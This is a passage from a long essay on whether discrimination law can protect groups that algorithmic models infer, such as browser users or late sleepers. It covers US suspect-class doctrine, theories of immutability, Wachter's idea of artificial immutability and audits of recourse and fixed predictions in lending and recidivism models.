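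The statute on genetic information is the closest precedent for protecting an unlisted cluster. It prohibits employers and health insurers from discriminating against people because of their genes, such as an inherited risk of cancer. Wachter, drawing on the philosopher Benjamin Eidelson, points out that society had not traditionally stigmatised people with genetic predispositions. Many of them would not know they belonged to such a group. Congress could therefore protect some inferred clusters without waiting for a history of mistreatment, if it could name them.

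Courts can interpret the grounds on these lists but cannot add new ones. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court held that an employer who fires someone for being gay or transgender does so because of sex. The test is whether the outcome would change if only the person's sex were different. If an employer fires a man for being attracted to men but would keep a woman who was attracted to men, his sex made the difference. The same test would not protect the browser users, because a hiring tool that rejects a woman for her browser would also reject a man with the same browser.

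### The constitutional test for suspect classes

The US Constitution does not list protected grounds. The Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment guarantees everyone the equal protection of the laws, and the Supreme Court has decided which kinds of unequal treatment to review strictly.

Almost every law sorts people, for example by income, age or profession. US courts normally apply rational-basis review to such laws, which means they uphold a law if it has a rational connection to a legitimate aim, and they accept "any reasonably conceivable state of facts" as support. A law that distinguishes by race must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and one that distinguishes by sex must be substantially related to an important objective. Judges call the groups that get more than rational-basis review suspect classes, or sometimes "quasi-suspect" classes if the review is not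 the strictest kind.

The test for a suspect class goes back to a footnote of 1938 about prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities", who may be unable to protect themselves through ordinary politics. Justice Amy Coney Barrett sets out its modern form in a separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025). Courts consider the following factors:

- whether the members have "obvious, immutable, or distinguishing characteristics" that define them as a discrete group;
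- whether the group has historically suffered discrimination;
- whether it is a minority or politically powerless.

Hardly any group passes this test. The Court has refused to treat people with mental disabilities, the elderly or the poor as suspect classes. Barrett writes that, as far as she can tell, the Court has never accepted a new class under it.

The US Supreme Court gave one reason in *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985). Cleburne, Texas, had refused a permit for a group home for thirteen people with intellectual disabilities, and a lower court had treated people with such disabilities as a quasi-suspect class. The Supreme Court declined to do so because it worried that, if it did, it would have no principled way to turn away other groups who faced some prejudice, had disabilities they could not change and lacked the power to get the laws they wanted. Its examples were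 the ageing, the disabled, the mentally ill and the infirm.

The Court was worried about a handful of groups, all of which people could recognise. Its concern applies much more strongly to the clusters a model produces, which can number in the thousands. If users of one browser were a suspect class, it would be hard to explain why users of another browser, or people who shop at night, were not.

The residents of the group home still won their case. The city let nursing homes, fraternity houses and apartment blocks open in the same area without a special permit, and the Court found no rational basis for treating this home differently. People outside the suspect classes therefore have some protection. But a public agency that uses a model will find its decisions easier to defend than the city did, because it can usually point to a correlation in its data.

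### Skrmetti and the cases on transgender athletes

In *Skrmetti*, the Court upheld a Tennessee law without deciding whether transgender people are a suspect class. The law banned doctors from giving minors puberty blockers or hormones to treat gender dysphoria, the distress that can arise when a person's gender identity and sex do not match. Doctors could still give minors the same drugs for other conditions, such as early puberty. The majority reasoned that the law sorted patients by age and medical use, not by sex or transgender status.

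The majority based this result on a 1974 case about an insurance programme that did not cover pregnancy. The programme divided people into pregnant women and everyone else. Because the second group also included women, the Court had held that the programme did not distinguish by sex. In *Skrmetti*, only transgender minors wanted the drugs for the banned purpose, but the minors who could still get them included transgender and other patients. So the law did not classify by transgender status, and a challenger would have had to show that it was a pretext for discrimination.

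This reasoning makes it hard to challenge proxies under the Constitution. Suppose all 150 users of a browser are women, and a state agency's hiring tool lowers their scores for using it. The people who don't use the browser include both women and men, so the tool doesn't classify by sex unless the agency chose the browser as a pretext for sex discrimination. The women could still bring a disparate-impact claim under Title VII.

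Barrett, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, would have gone further and held that transgender people are not a suspect class. She argued that transgender status is not fixed or ascertainable at birth, that the group is too "large, diverse, and amorphous", and that courts should not second-guess legislatures on medical policy. She also argued that only discrimination by law counts as historical discrimination, partly because judges can check whether past statutes singled out a group but are badly placed to measure how much private discrimination it has suffered. According to the ABA Journal, Justice Samuel Alito thought the Tennessee law did target transgender people but was subject only to rational-basis review. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor would have reviewed the law more strictly.

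No unlisted cluster could pass Barrett's version of the test, because a group that a company's software assembled last year has no history of hostile statutes, however badly companies treat it now. Incomprehensible clusters fail at an earlier step, because nobody could say which characteristics make them a discrete group.

Her version is not the law, and it has critics. *Deconstructing the Immutability and Political Powerlessness Standards in Justice Barrett's Skrmetti Concurrence* argues that precedent does not support her reading of immutability. *Skrmetti's Mistake* makes the more basic objection that a court denies equal protection when it decides at the outset which groups deserve more of it. If courts accepted this objection, unlisted groups would no longer start at a disadvantage. But courts would need another way to avoid examining every tax bracket and licensing rule closely, which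 is the problem the test for suspect classes was meant to solve.

A year later, in *West Virginia v. B. P. J.* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld laws in West Virginia and Idaho that limit girls' and women's sports teams to "biological females". It said that the laws distinguished by biological sex, not transgender status, and would pass either rational-basis or intermediate review. Dorf on Law's *The BPJ Majority Adopts the Bostock Dissenters' Methodology* (2026) welcomes the fact that the Court did not require a suspect trait to be ascertainable at birth. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has still not decided how strictly to review laws that classify by transgender status, and the federal appeals courts disagree.

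*B. P. J.* also bears on the complaint of people like Alice, who must pay a large deposit although she has never missed a payment. The athletes argued that the general rule was wrong about them because puberty blockers or hormones had removed any physical advantage. The Court answered that under intermediate review, courts consider how well a rule fits the overall problem, not whether it fits each individual case. Even a group that gets stricter review has no right to a correct prediction about every member.

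This constitutional law binds only government. Barrett writes that the Fourteenth Amendment "constrains state action, not private conduct". A city that uses a model to allocate housing must comply with it, but a private bank, insurer or employer need not. Even if the Supreme Court declared users of a particular browser a suspect class, a private employer could still reject them unless a statute prohibited it.

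### Four criteria

The constitutional test still matters for private models, because it is one of the few places where judges have said what makes a group worth protecting. Scholars have used it, together with European law, to look for general reasons behind the lists. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius give immutability, prejudice, vulnerability and a history of exclusion. Wachter arrives at a slightly different set, and notes that scholars disagree about whether a group must meet all of its criteria or only some:

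- Immutability and choice: people should not lose out because of something they did not choose and cannot change, or a choice as fundamental as their religion.
- Relevance: a characteristic should not count if it has nothing to do with the decision, as race has nothing to do with merit.
- Historical disadvantage: the law should protect groups that have suffered serious and lasting disadvantage in several areas of life.
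- Social salience: a group qualifies only if seeing someone as a member affects how people treat them in many settings.

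## Immutability and choice

People often explain the protection of race and sex by pointing out that nobody chooses them. Lawyers call such traits immutable. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People should bear burdens only for what they control.
2. Some traits are outside their control.
3. So decisions that impose burdens should not rest on those traits.

Clarke (2015), in *Against Immutability*, finds the first premise in John Stuart Mill's writing on sex and race, and connects it with luck egalitarianism, the theory that inequalities are unfair when they result from luck rather than choice.

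The second premise is ambiguous because "control" can refer to the past or the future. Someone with a criminal record chose to commit the crime but cannot now undo the conviction. Someone who uses the browser that came with their phone did not choose it but could replace it in a few minutes. Courts have disagreed about what counts as control, and there are now three versions of the argument.

### Traits fixed at birth

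The narrowest version covers traits that people acquire at birth. Four US Supreme Court justices relied on it in *Frontiero v. Richardson* (1973), in which the Court struck down a rule on military benefits for spouses. A serviceman got extra benefits for his wife automatically, while a servicewoman got them for her husband only if she provided more than half of his support. The four justices reasoned that sex is an "immutable characteristic determined solely by the accident of birth", and that "legal burdens should bear some relationship to individual responsibility".

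They took that principle from a case decided the year before, in which a workers' compensation scheme had denied benefits to a dead man's children because he had not married their mother. Clarke points out that illegitimacy is a social category, so even this version covers more than biology. The principle has also influenced legislators. A senator who supported the 2008 law on genetic information argued that people are born with their DNA and have no choice about it.

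The Supreme Court has never treated immutability as either necessary or sufficient for strict review. It has treated laws that disadvantage foreigners as suspect, even though foreigners can become citizens. In 1976 it upheld a law that made police officers retire at fifty, although people cannot change their age. Justice Barrett's argument about transgender status in *Skrmetti* still relied partly on the idea that an immutable trait is one fixed at birth.

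### Traits that cost too much to change

Canadian courts use a broader version. Section 15 of Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms lists protected grounds, and courts can add analogous ones. John Corbiere lived away from his Indigenous band's reserve, and the Indian Act let only members who lived on the reserve vote in band elections. The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Corbiere v Canada* (2009) explains that he argued "aboriginality-residence" was an analogous ground. The Supreme Court of Canada agreed in 1999 and struck down the voting rule, which the Centre for First Nations Governance's *Corbiere v. Canada (Minister of Indian and Northern Affairs)* describes as a violation of section 15.

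The majority held that an analogous ground must be immutable, either actually, like race, or "constructively", like religion. A trait is constructively immutable if a person can change it only with unacceptable harm to their identity. A band member living in a city could in principle move back to the reserve, but might have to give up a home and a job. A member who stayed in the city would lose any say in how the band is run.

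In *Corbiere*, the Canadian judges distinguished a band member's decision about where to live from the ordinary decision of where to live, and they did not protect place of residence in general. The case would therefore give little help to a driver who pays more because of an apartment number.

Some US courts have also treated immutability as a question of how hard a trait is to change. Clarke describes a 2014 decision on same-sex marriage in which a federal appeals court looked for characteristics that were "at least tenacious", and contrasted them with the length of a person's fingernails. This test is more realistic, since few traits are impossible to change, but a judge then has to decide how hard the change must be.

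### Traits that nobody should have to change

The third version does not depend on how hard a trait is to change. Judge William Norris set it out in 1989, in the case of a soldier whom the US Army had refused to re-enlist because he was gay. Norris called a trait immutable if it is "so central to a person's identity that it would be abhorrent" for the government to penalise someone for refusing to change it, however easy the change might be. He thought it obvious that a cheap and painless way to change skin colour would not make racial discrimination more acceptable, as it would if only the difficulty of change mattered.

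The law may protect a trait because changing it would hurt or because it is central to a person's identity. These reasons overlap, since giving up a central trait usually hurts. The *Corbiere* majority used both and added that the government has no legitimate interest in expecting people to change such traits. Many US courts now use a single test, under which a trait counts as immutable if a person either cannot change it or should not have to.

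### A job offer and a hairstyle

US courts also use immutability to decide how far a listed ground extends. In 2010 Chastity Jones, a Black woman, applied for a job answering telephones at Catastrophe Management Solutions, a claims-processing company in Alabama. The company offered her the job, but its human resources manager then told her she could not have it with dreadlocks, because "they tend to get messy, although I'm not saying yours are". Jones refused to cut them, and the company withdrew the offer.

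The EEOC sued for race discrimination under Title VII and lost. According to Mintz's *Employer’s No Dreadlock Policy Did Not Violate Title VII, Says Eleventh Circuit* (2016), the appeals court held that the statute protects people "with respect to their immutable characteristics, but not their cultural practices". Turner's *On Locs, “Race,” and Title VII* (2020) notes that the judges used mid-twentieth-century dictionaries to read "race" as a biological category rather than a social one.

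In *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Catastrophe Management Solutions* (2017), a case about dreadlocks, Eleventh Circuit judges disagreed about what "immutable" means when the court voted not to rehear the case. An earlier court had allowed a Black woman to sue over her Afro. Judge Beverly Martin asked how an Afro, which can be cut or straightened, could be immutable if dreadlocks were not. Judge Adalberto Jordan answered that she had confused altering a trait with masking it. He reasoned that people cannot alter their hair's texture, because straightened hair eventually returns to its natural state. He read the EEOC's complaint as presenting dreadlocks as a style that suits Black hair rather than as its natural state, while Martin read it as alleging that dreadlocks form naturally.

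Martin also argued that the Supreme Court had rejected any immutability requirement in a 1989 case. An accounting firm had refused to make Ann Hopkins a partner, and some partners had complained that she was too aggressive for a woman. Hopkins could have changed her manner, but the Court let her rely on the complaints. Jordan replied that the complaints mattered only as evidence that the firm had held her sex against her.

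Whichever judge was right about the precedents, the ban's effect on Black applicants as a group has little to do with whether Jones could change her hair. If Black people wear dreadlocks more often than others do, a ban will exclude more of them, even if they could all change their hair. Jordan acknowledged that this point would fit a disparate-impact claim better, but the EEOC had not brought one. If software that scores video interviews gives lower scores to applicants with dreadlocks, the correlation with race makes dreadlocks a proxy, and an auditor can measure that correlation without deciding whether dreadlocks are immutable. California and more than twenty other states have since prohibited discrimination based on hairstyle.

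### Immigration as a choice

Choice affected how strictly the European Court of Human Rights reviewed a housing law in *Bah v. the United Kingdom* (2011). Ms Bah, from Sierra Leone, had permission to live in Britain indefinitely. Her teenage son joined her on condition that he did not rely on public funds, and her landlord then asked them to leave. Parents who become homeless through no fault of their own normally get priority for social housing, but the law disregarded children subject to immigration control, so Bah got no priority. She had to rent privately outside her borough and got social housing seventeen months later.

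The British government argued that immigration status was a legal status, not a personal characteristic, so the Convention's ban on discrimination did not cover it. Peroni and Timmer (2011) explain that the Court rejected this argument because in earlier cases it had accepted statuses that were not innate. But according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *United Kingdom justified in differentiating between social housing applicants*, the Court required less weighty reasons from the state than it would for an inherent characteristic such as sex or nationality, because immigration status involves an element of choice. It accepted the shortage of social housing as sufficient reason and ruled against Bah.

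The Court's reasoning fits the facts badly. Bah lost her priority because of her son's immigration status, and a 13-year-old has little say in where his family lives. In a comparable case in 1982, the US Supreme Court struck down a Texas law that kept undocumented children out of public schools. It conceded that their status was not "absolutely immutable" but recognised that children have little control over it.

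The Strasbourg court has since extended the role of choice. Latvia did not count some years of Soviet-era work towards the pensions of permanent residents who lacked citizenship. The Court found this discriminatory in 2009 but accepted it in 2022, largely because the residents could have applied to become citizens. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius cite nationality as an example of a status that the Court did not regard as a choice, because it is relatively difficult to change. The 2022 ruling suggests that judges can change whether they treat a trait as a choice even when the trait itself has not changed.

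### Talent and religion

The immutability argument has two well-known counterexamples. Music schools select students by talent, which is largely unchosen, and almost every discrimination law protects religion even though people can change it, at least in theory.

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius add that states may stop some people with serious mental disorders from adopting a child. Wachter mentions child labour laws, which restrict children because of their age, which they cannot control. She also cites the legal scholar Patrick Shin, who lists zodiac signs, singing ability and mathematical skill as immutable traits that an employer could use without discriminating in the legal sense.

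These examples show that the first premise is too strong. A more plausible premise is that people should not bear burdens for what they cannot control unless there is a good reason. A music school has one, since it exists to train musicians.

John Hart Ely, a constitutional scholar, thought that this reply conceded the argument. If talent is acceptable because it is relevant and race is unacceptable because it is not, relevance decides both cases. "At that point there's not much left of the immutability theory, is there?" he wrote. Ely goes too far, because lack of control could still affect how good the reason has to be. A borrower who pays more because of late payments can start paying on time, but one who pays more because of a genetic condition cannot change it, and the lender ought to justify that extra burden.

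Clarke objects that such reasoning makes discrimination based on irrelevant traits less suspect when people can change them, which would allow those in power to demand conformity. Jews can often conceal their religion more easily than Black people can conceal their race, but that does not make anti-Semitic laws more legitimate than racist ones. Her objection defeats the view that anyone who can change a trait has no complaint, but it is compatible with the weaker view that being unable to change adds to a complaint that may already be serious.

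Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius give the best reply on religion. They use a distinction from human rights law between the *forum internum*, the inner core of belief, and the *forum externum*, its outward expression. Holding a belief belongs to the core. Nobody can reasonably expect a person to change their conscience, so a belief is not a choice in the relevant sense, even though people sometimes convert. Wearing a headscarf at work is an outward expression, which European courts weigh against other interests, such as an employer's wish to appear neutral.

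On this account, protection weakens gradually with distance from the core. Attending a religious ceremony is outward behaviour, but the law should rarely count it against anyone because it is so close to religious belief. The authors place same-sex partners who live together in a similar position. They concede that the spectrum is hard to turn into a list of grounds, because it is often unclear which parts of a ground people can reasonably be expected to change. The distinction does explain why the law protects some changeable traits, but only those that express a conviction or an identity, and going to bed at four in the morning usually expresses neither.

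### Clarke's objection about blame

Clarke, a law professor, objects that if a lack of choice makes discrimination worse, then choice must make it more acceptable, and judges have to decide whether people are to blame for their own condition. Her examples include obesity, pregnancy and criminal records. US courts have often refused to treat obesity as a disability, and she attributes this partly to the belief that people could lose weight by eating differently. Heart disease also depends partly on behaviour, but the law protects people who have it.

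Such judgments are unreliable as well as intrusive. Clarke cites psychological research which found that observers who already disapprove of a person exaggerate how much control that person had. A judge who dislikes a group may therefore be quicker to conclude that its members chose their situation, and the test will then give the least protection to the people who face the most prejudice.

Clarke argues that the identity version only hides the moral judgment, though it appears to avoid the problem because it can protect a religion that a person has chosen. Norris himself wrote that nobody could seriously argue that burglars form a suspect class. But a burglar might regard burglary as central to who they are, so a judge must first decide which identities are morally acceptable, and the idea of identity doesn't help with that decision.

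The identity version also leaves out people who are ashamed of a trait or don't care about it. Few people with HIV would describe the virus as essential to their personality. In the 1989 debate on the Americans with Disabilities Act, Senator Jesse Helms complained that the law would stop employers from applying moral standards to HIV-positive applicants. Congress covered them anyway, according to Clarke out of compassion. She adds that calling a trait central can reinforce a stereotype. If a criminal record were central to someone's personality, for example, an employer would have more reason to expect another crime.

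Peroni and Timmer object to *Bah* on similar grounds. They think courts should look at how society has treated a group, not at whether its members could have avoided belonging to it. Clarke thinks employment law should focus on unreasonable and systemic bias.

Immutability also has defenders. Clarke discusses Sharona Hoffman, a law professor who argues that the combined test explains which traits US employment law protects, and who would extend it to appearance, political affiliation and parenthood. Her account may describe the law fairly, but it doesn't answer the objection about blame. A better answer is that every criterion requires moral judgment. Someone also has to decide which biases are unreasonable, and people will disagree about that.

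Responsibility also seems to matter in some decisions. Few people object when a car insurer charges more for a speeding conviction, partly because the driver could have slowed down. The higher price may also discourage speeding, although Clarke warns that courts rarely check whether such penalties change behaviour. These reasons don't apply to most inferred clusters. When a Dutch insurer charges more for apartment 4A, the tenant's choice to live there doesn't help to justify the surcharge, because the tenant did nothing wrong by moving in and the insurer isn't trying to stop anyone from living there.

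### Dog owners, late sleepers and browser users

People are not born dog owners, so they fail the birth version. They have a better case under the cost version, because someone who has had a dog for ten years would find it very painful to give it away. But the Canadian test concerns the cost to a person's identity, and a court would probably see the loss of a pet as a cause of grief rather than a change in who the owner is, though some owners would disagree. Clarke quotes the legal scholar Jed Rubenfeld, who asked, "Where is our self-definition not at stake?" A court that accepted dog owners under the identity version would find it hard to refuse gardeners or football fans. Owners of guide dogs are different, because having a guide dog is a proxy for disability.

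People with unusual sleeping hours are a harder case. Suppose a lender's model gives lower scores to applicants whose phones are active at three in the morning. Wachter cites Tal Zarsky, another legal scholar, for the view that sleeping habits fall outside discrimination law because they are not central to a person's self-determination. That disposes of the identity version, but the answers under the other two depend on why each person is awake:

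- Some people have a naturally late body clock, which is partly inherited.
- A night-shift nurse could keep normal hours only by changing jobs.
- The parent of a newborn has no real alternative for several months.
- Someone with severe insomnia may have a disability.
- A student may just like watching films at night and could stop tomorrow.

The model gives everyone in the cluster the same low score because their phone records look alike. Courts developed the idea of immutability for traits such as sex and race, where it makes sense to ask whether members of the group can change the trait. That question has no single answer for this cluster, because its members' records look alike for different reasons.

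Users of a particular browser fail all the usual tests of immutability. They weren't born using it, they can usually replace it in minutes for free, and hardly anyone considers it part of their identity. A few can't easily switch, such as people whose employer controls their computer, or blind people whose screen reader works best with one browser. If enough of the browser's users were blind, it would be a proxy for disability. Users who can switch easily could escape a low score by doing so, but only if they knew that the browser mattered. Wachter extends immutability to cover people who have no way of knowing this.

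Wachter concludes that groups such as dog owners may go unprotected because they are defined neither by an immutable characteristic nor by a fundamental choice. The combined test covers traits that people cannot change and choices so important that nobody should interfere with them. Most everyday behaviour is neither. Models often learn from records of this behaviour, such as what people buy, when they are online and whether they play video games, so the test will not cover many of the clusters they produce.

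### Whether choice is a reason not to audit

The conclusion of the immutability argument, that decisions should not rest on traits people can't control, does not imply that decisions may rest on any trait they can control. But Clarke is right that if a lack of choice matters, having a choice must matter too. Other things being equal, the browser users have a weaker complaint than people whom a tool rejects for something they cannot change. An auditor with time for only one comparison could reasonably examine the trait people cannot change rather than browser use.

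In *Bah*, the Court required less justification from Britain because there was an element of choice, but it still required some. Bah could demand a justification because the rule was in a published statute. The applicants in the hiring example have no such rule to read, and they will not know that there is anything to justify unless somebody compares the selection rate of the browser's users with everyone else's.

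It is also hard in practice to use choice to decide which clusters to leave out, because an auditor would have to do most of the audit to learn whether a cluster's members chose the behavior they share. For example, an auditor who dismissed late sleepers as people with a bad habit would never learn how many of them were nurses working night shifts. Finding out would require identifying the cluster, checking its outcomes and asking some of its members why they were awake.

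## Artificial immutability: categories a person cannot control

Wachter calls a characteristic artificially immutable if people cannot in practice know, understand or change it because of the way a model groups them. For example, most users of a particular browser could switch, but an applicant who doesn't know that a hiring tool uses browser data may lose out just as if they couldn't. Wachter developed this theory after concluding that inferred clusters rarely meet the existing criteria for protection, and she hopes it can bring them within discrimination law.

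### Five sources of artificial immutability

Wachter names five conditions that can take a characteristic out of a person's control:

- Opacity means that people lack information about the decision. A borrower may not know that a lender records how fast they scroll through its website.
- Vagueness means that people get some information but too little to act on. A bank might disclose that it looks at applicants' Facebook friends without explaining which friends count against them.
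- Instability means that the criteria change, often because the model keeps learning from new data. A shopping habit that helps an applicant in March might hurt them in June.
- Involuntariness and invisibility concern behaviour that people don't control or don't notice. Software that scores video interviews can track eye movements, breathing and sweat.
- Lack of a social concept means that nobody has a word for the group. Signals from a phone's motion sensor could sort applicants into groups that match no kind of person anyone would recognise.

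These conditions need different remedies. The browser users lack only information, so a sentence on the employer's website would solve the problem for most of them. Disclosure would not help an applicant whose eye movements count against them.

### Four marks of a good criterion

Wachter also says that a decision criterion should be stable, transparent, empirically coherent and ethically acceptable. A criterion is empirically coherent if it has a proven, or at least intuitive, link to what the decision is about.

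School grades do fairly well on this test. A pupil knows years in advance that universities will look at grades and can study to improve them. Wachter accepts that grades reflect racial and gender bias, but their link with academic success is at least easy to see. She contrasts grades with criteria such as dog ownership and zodiac signs, which have no such link. She separately lists unintuitive criteria, including judging creditworthiness by whether borrowers use capital letters on forms. A lender could make this criterion transparent and stable by publishing it and keeping it for ten years, but borrowers would still wonder how it relates to repaying a loan.

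The four marks are meant as a compromise. Employers want some discretion, for instance to judge whether a candidate will get on with the team. Candidates want to know that the degree they start now will still count when they finish it.

### The argument in steps

Wachter's case for legal protection runs roughly as follows:

1. Discrimination law aims to protect people's ability to plan their lives and obtain basic goods, such as education, work, credit, housing and healthcare.
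2. People can plan for these goods only if they have some control over the criteria that decide who gets them.
3. Knowing a criterion does not give people control unless they can also act on it.
4. Models often use criteria that people cannot know, understand or change.
5. So these models do the same harm as decisions based on immutable traits, and the law should treat their criteria with similar suspicion.

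The claim about models is the least contentious premise, since companies rarely explain their models in detail and many models use behaviour that people hardly notice.

### How much control people can expect

Wachter sometimes states the demand for control very strongly, writing that criteria should be "based solely on characteristics within a person's control", with exceptions such as good eyesight for pilots. Taken literally, this would rule out most statistical prediction, because few borrowers know how a lender weighs the entries in their credit history, and none can control how similar borrowers behaved. It would also rule out ordinary job interviews, because candidates don't know exactly what the interviewer wants, a different interviewer might want something else, and nervous people can't stop themselves from sweating.

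The philosopher Hinsch (2026) argues in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* that everyone infers what they cannot observe from what they can, and that this is not wrong in itself. For example, someone who has been attacked by dogs several times will expect other dogs to attack.

Elsewhere Wachter makes a weaker and more plausible claim. She writes that artificial immutability establishes only that people lack control over a criterion, and leaves open whether a company may use it anyway. On this reading, the company owes people a justification. Wachter links the theory to a "right to reasonable inferences" that she proposed in other work. A company would have to show in advance that its data are an acceptable basis for the inference, that the inference is relevant to the decision, and that its methods are accurate and statistically reliable. People could challenge unreasonable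 inferences afterwards. In *AI and anti-discrimination law*, a comment on a talk by Wachter, Brand (2022) applies the idea to a loan refused because of the applicant's browser, which may accurately explain the refusal without being a valid reason for it.

The weaker claim still covers many models. If most models are opaque to the people they score, most need a justification, and a regulator with a small staff would get little help from the theory in deciding where to start.

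The five sources do not separate a trivial advertisement from a refused loan. A model that decides who sees an ad for dog food may use click patterns that are just as opaque and unstable as anything in a credit model. Only the loan is one of the basic goods in the first premise, so the theory needs a separate condition about the stakes. Some ads would meet that condition, such as a job ad shown only to certain people.

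Hinsch defines discrimination by the unreasonable burdens that a practice imposes on people, whatever trait it uses to pick them out, and he thinks these burdens are what make it wrong. He also thinks that rejection by one biased employer is very different from rejection nearly everywhere. If he is right, a rule that sorts people by web browser matters little when one shop uses it, but a great deal when it is part of a hiring tool that hundreds of employers buy. He seems right about scale, although a single refusal can also be a heavy burden, for instance if only one bank in the area offers mortgages.

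### Transparency without control

Wachter argues that disclosure loses much of its value if people cannot act on it. In her example, a candidate who learns that eye-tracking software is being used still cannot decide how their eyes will move.

This is true if the only purpose of disclosure is to help people raise their scores. But a candidate who knows about the software can apply somewhere else, and one with an eye condition might discover that they have a claim for disability discrimination. Wachter accepts that more transparency would partly remedy the problem, but for the browser users it would remedy almost all of it.

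That makes the theory hard to use for deciding which groups to protect. An applicant's browser is artificially immutable at an employer that keeps its criteria secret, but is an ordinary choice at an employer that publishes them, even if the same people apply to both. Artificial immutability is therefore a property of the decision process, and a legislature could hardly list it as a protected ground alongside sex and religion. A law on explanations and human review, such as Colorado's, fits the theory better because it applies to anyone who gets an unfavorable decision, whatever group they are in.

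### Rules that people can game

Wachter mentions evidence that people who apply for jobs through Chrome do better than those who use a browser that came with their computer. If an employer announced that it preferred Chrome, most applicants would switch, the browser would stop predicting anything, and the employer would look for another signal. So transparency and stability, two of Wachter's four marks, can conflict when a criterion only correlates with what the employer wants.

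A lender that judges borrowers on missed payments has no reason to drop that criterion when people start paying on time, because they become better risks. Control over a criterion is worth more to people when what they do to meet it also changes the outcome it is supposed to predict. A criterion that people can game helps them only for a while, and mostly helps those who hear about it early.

The risk of gaming also gives companies a reason to prefer characteristics that people can't change. *Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) measured how much accuracy is lost this way in a model that detects automated accounts, or bots, on Twitter, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The most accurate model scored 0.763, but 60 per cent of its predictions were open to gaming. A model restricted to features that accounts could not change was immune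 to gaming but scored only 0.570. The researchers then checked 901 models against a realistic description of what a bot can change. Of these, 76 passed, and the best scored 0.727, with 9.9 per cent of its predictions open to gaming.

Bot accounts on Twitter should not be able to control how they are classified. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) likewise argues that malicious users should not be able to evade a content filter, whereas lending and hiring models should respond to what people do. Loan applicants, unlike bots, have a claim to some control, but a lender may have the same commercial reason as Twitter to deny it.

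### Unequal treatment or loss of autonomy

Suppose a bank judges all its customers by the same secret and shifting criteria. The rejected customers cannot plan, and neither can the approved ones, who don't know why they succeeded and may be rejected next year. It is hard to call this loss of control discrimination, because it affects all customers equally.

A complaint is comparative if a person objects to getting less than others, and non-comparative if they object to getting less than they are owed, however others fare. The literature on algorithmic fairness contains both kinds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*. Wachter has a reason to make her complaint about lost control non-comparative. Discrimination cases usually need a group that fared better, and inferred clusters may have no stable or recognisable group to compare them with. Mélanie Gornet,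 who commented on the same talk as Brand, points to another advantage, which is that a standard based on individual rights would not allow a system to make groups equal by treating everybody badly.

But the argument then depends heavily on its first premise. Discrimination law protects access to jobs and loans, but that doesn't make everything that blocks access discrimination. For example, a lottery for university places gives applicants no control over the result but treats them all alike. Wachter herself notes that discrimination law contains no right to rational decisions, and that many scholars don't consider random decisions discriminatory. Her theory gives a good reason to regulate opaque decisions about important goods, but a weaker reason to do so through discrimination law. Consumer law might be more suitable.

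Geddes (2022) describes a different loss of autonomy, in which an algorithm predicts what a person will do from what statistically similar people did. Alice, who must pay a large electricity deposit although she has never missed a payment, could object to this even if the company published its rule. More control over the criteria would help her only if she could leave the group.

Wachter's complaint also has a comparative version. If most rejected applicants can improve their chances by changing something but the members of one cluster cannot, those members have less control than other applicants. An auditor can measure that difference, at least when people understand the features.

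### A scorecard

Recourse is a person's ability to get a different decision by changing something they control. A prediction is fixed if no change the person can make would alter it.

A hypothetical lender approves anyone with at least 6 points. It gives applicants 3 points for a certain browsing pattern, 2 for an income above some level and 3 for no missed payments on record.

| Income high enough | No missed payments | Total without the pattern | Total with the pattern |
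|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 3 |
| Yes | No | 2 | 5 |
| No | Yes | 3 | 6 |
| Yes | Yes | 5 | 8 |

Someone who cannot change their browsing pattern can reach at most 5 points, so the lender will refuse them even if they earn well and always pay on time. The table also shows that income never changes the decision, because its 2 points never raise anyone's score from below 6 to 6 or more. The lender could truthfully tell a rejected applicant that their low income had counted against them, but a higher income would not get them the loan.

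Kothari and colleagues turn this kind of check into an audit. The auditor lists every set of features a person could reach and gets the model's prediction for each. If all the predictions are refusals, the person has no recourse. For artificial immutability, the result depends heavily on what the auditor assumes people can change. Suppose the lender refuses 100 applicants without the pattern, 20 of whom cannot change it because their employer controls their computer. The other 80 could change it but don't know that it matters. If missed payments eventually disappear from the record, an audit of what people are able to change will find 20 fixed predictions. If the auditor also treats undisclosed features as unchangeable, the number rises to 100, and the additional 80 are the people whom disclosure could help.

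Applicants can have recourse and still be treated unequally. If the lender lowers the pass mark to 5, applicants without the pattern can succeed only with both a high enough income and a clean payment record, while applicants with the pattern need just one of the two. An auditor who looked only for fixed predictions might find none and miss that the scorecard still makes it harder for one group to get a loan. Comparing approval rates alone would show the gap but not whether the rejected applicants could do anything about it.

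### Fixed predictions in real data

Berk Ustun, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, has worked with several groups on finding fixed predictions, which a person cannot change. A real model may allow too many combinations of features to check one by one, so Cheon and colleagues take a random sample. They define responsiveness as the probability that a randomly chosen feasible change produces the desired prediction. If 10 per cent of feasible changes worked, the chance of 29 random ones all failing would be 0.9 to the power of 29, or just under 5 per cent. So if all 29 fail, an auditor can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 10 per cent work. An auditor would need 299 failures and no successes to show that fewer than 1 per cent work.

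They applied the test to a model that predicted whether people released in New York State would be rearrested within three years, using records of 29,400 defendants. They assumed that defendants could clear their prior arrests and take part in more programmes, but could not change their age or sentence. Of the defendants predicted to be rearrested, 17.3 per cent had fixed predictions, meaning that less than 1 per cent of the feasible changes would have altered the prediction. A few of these people may therefore have had some unlikely way to change theirs. But people can't usually erase their arrests, so the share without any realistic recourse is probably higher. When the researchers let one feature at a time vary, age at release and a record of drug abuse were the main causes of fixed predictions.

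### Regions in which nobody has recourse

An audit of existing records can miss people who have not applied yet. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents a method for finding confined regions, which are ranges of features within which no possible person can change their prediction by any action available to them. The method searches for the largest such region and for a proof that it is confined.

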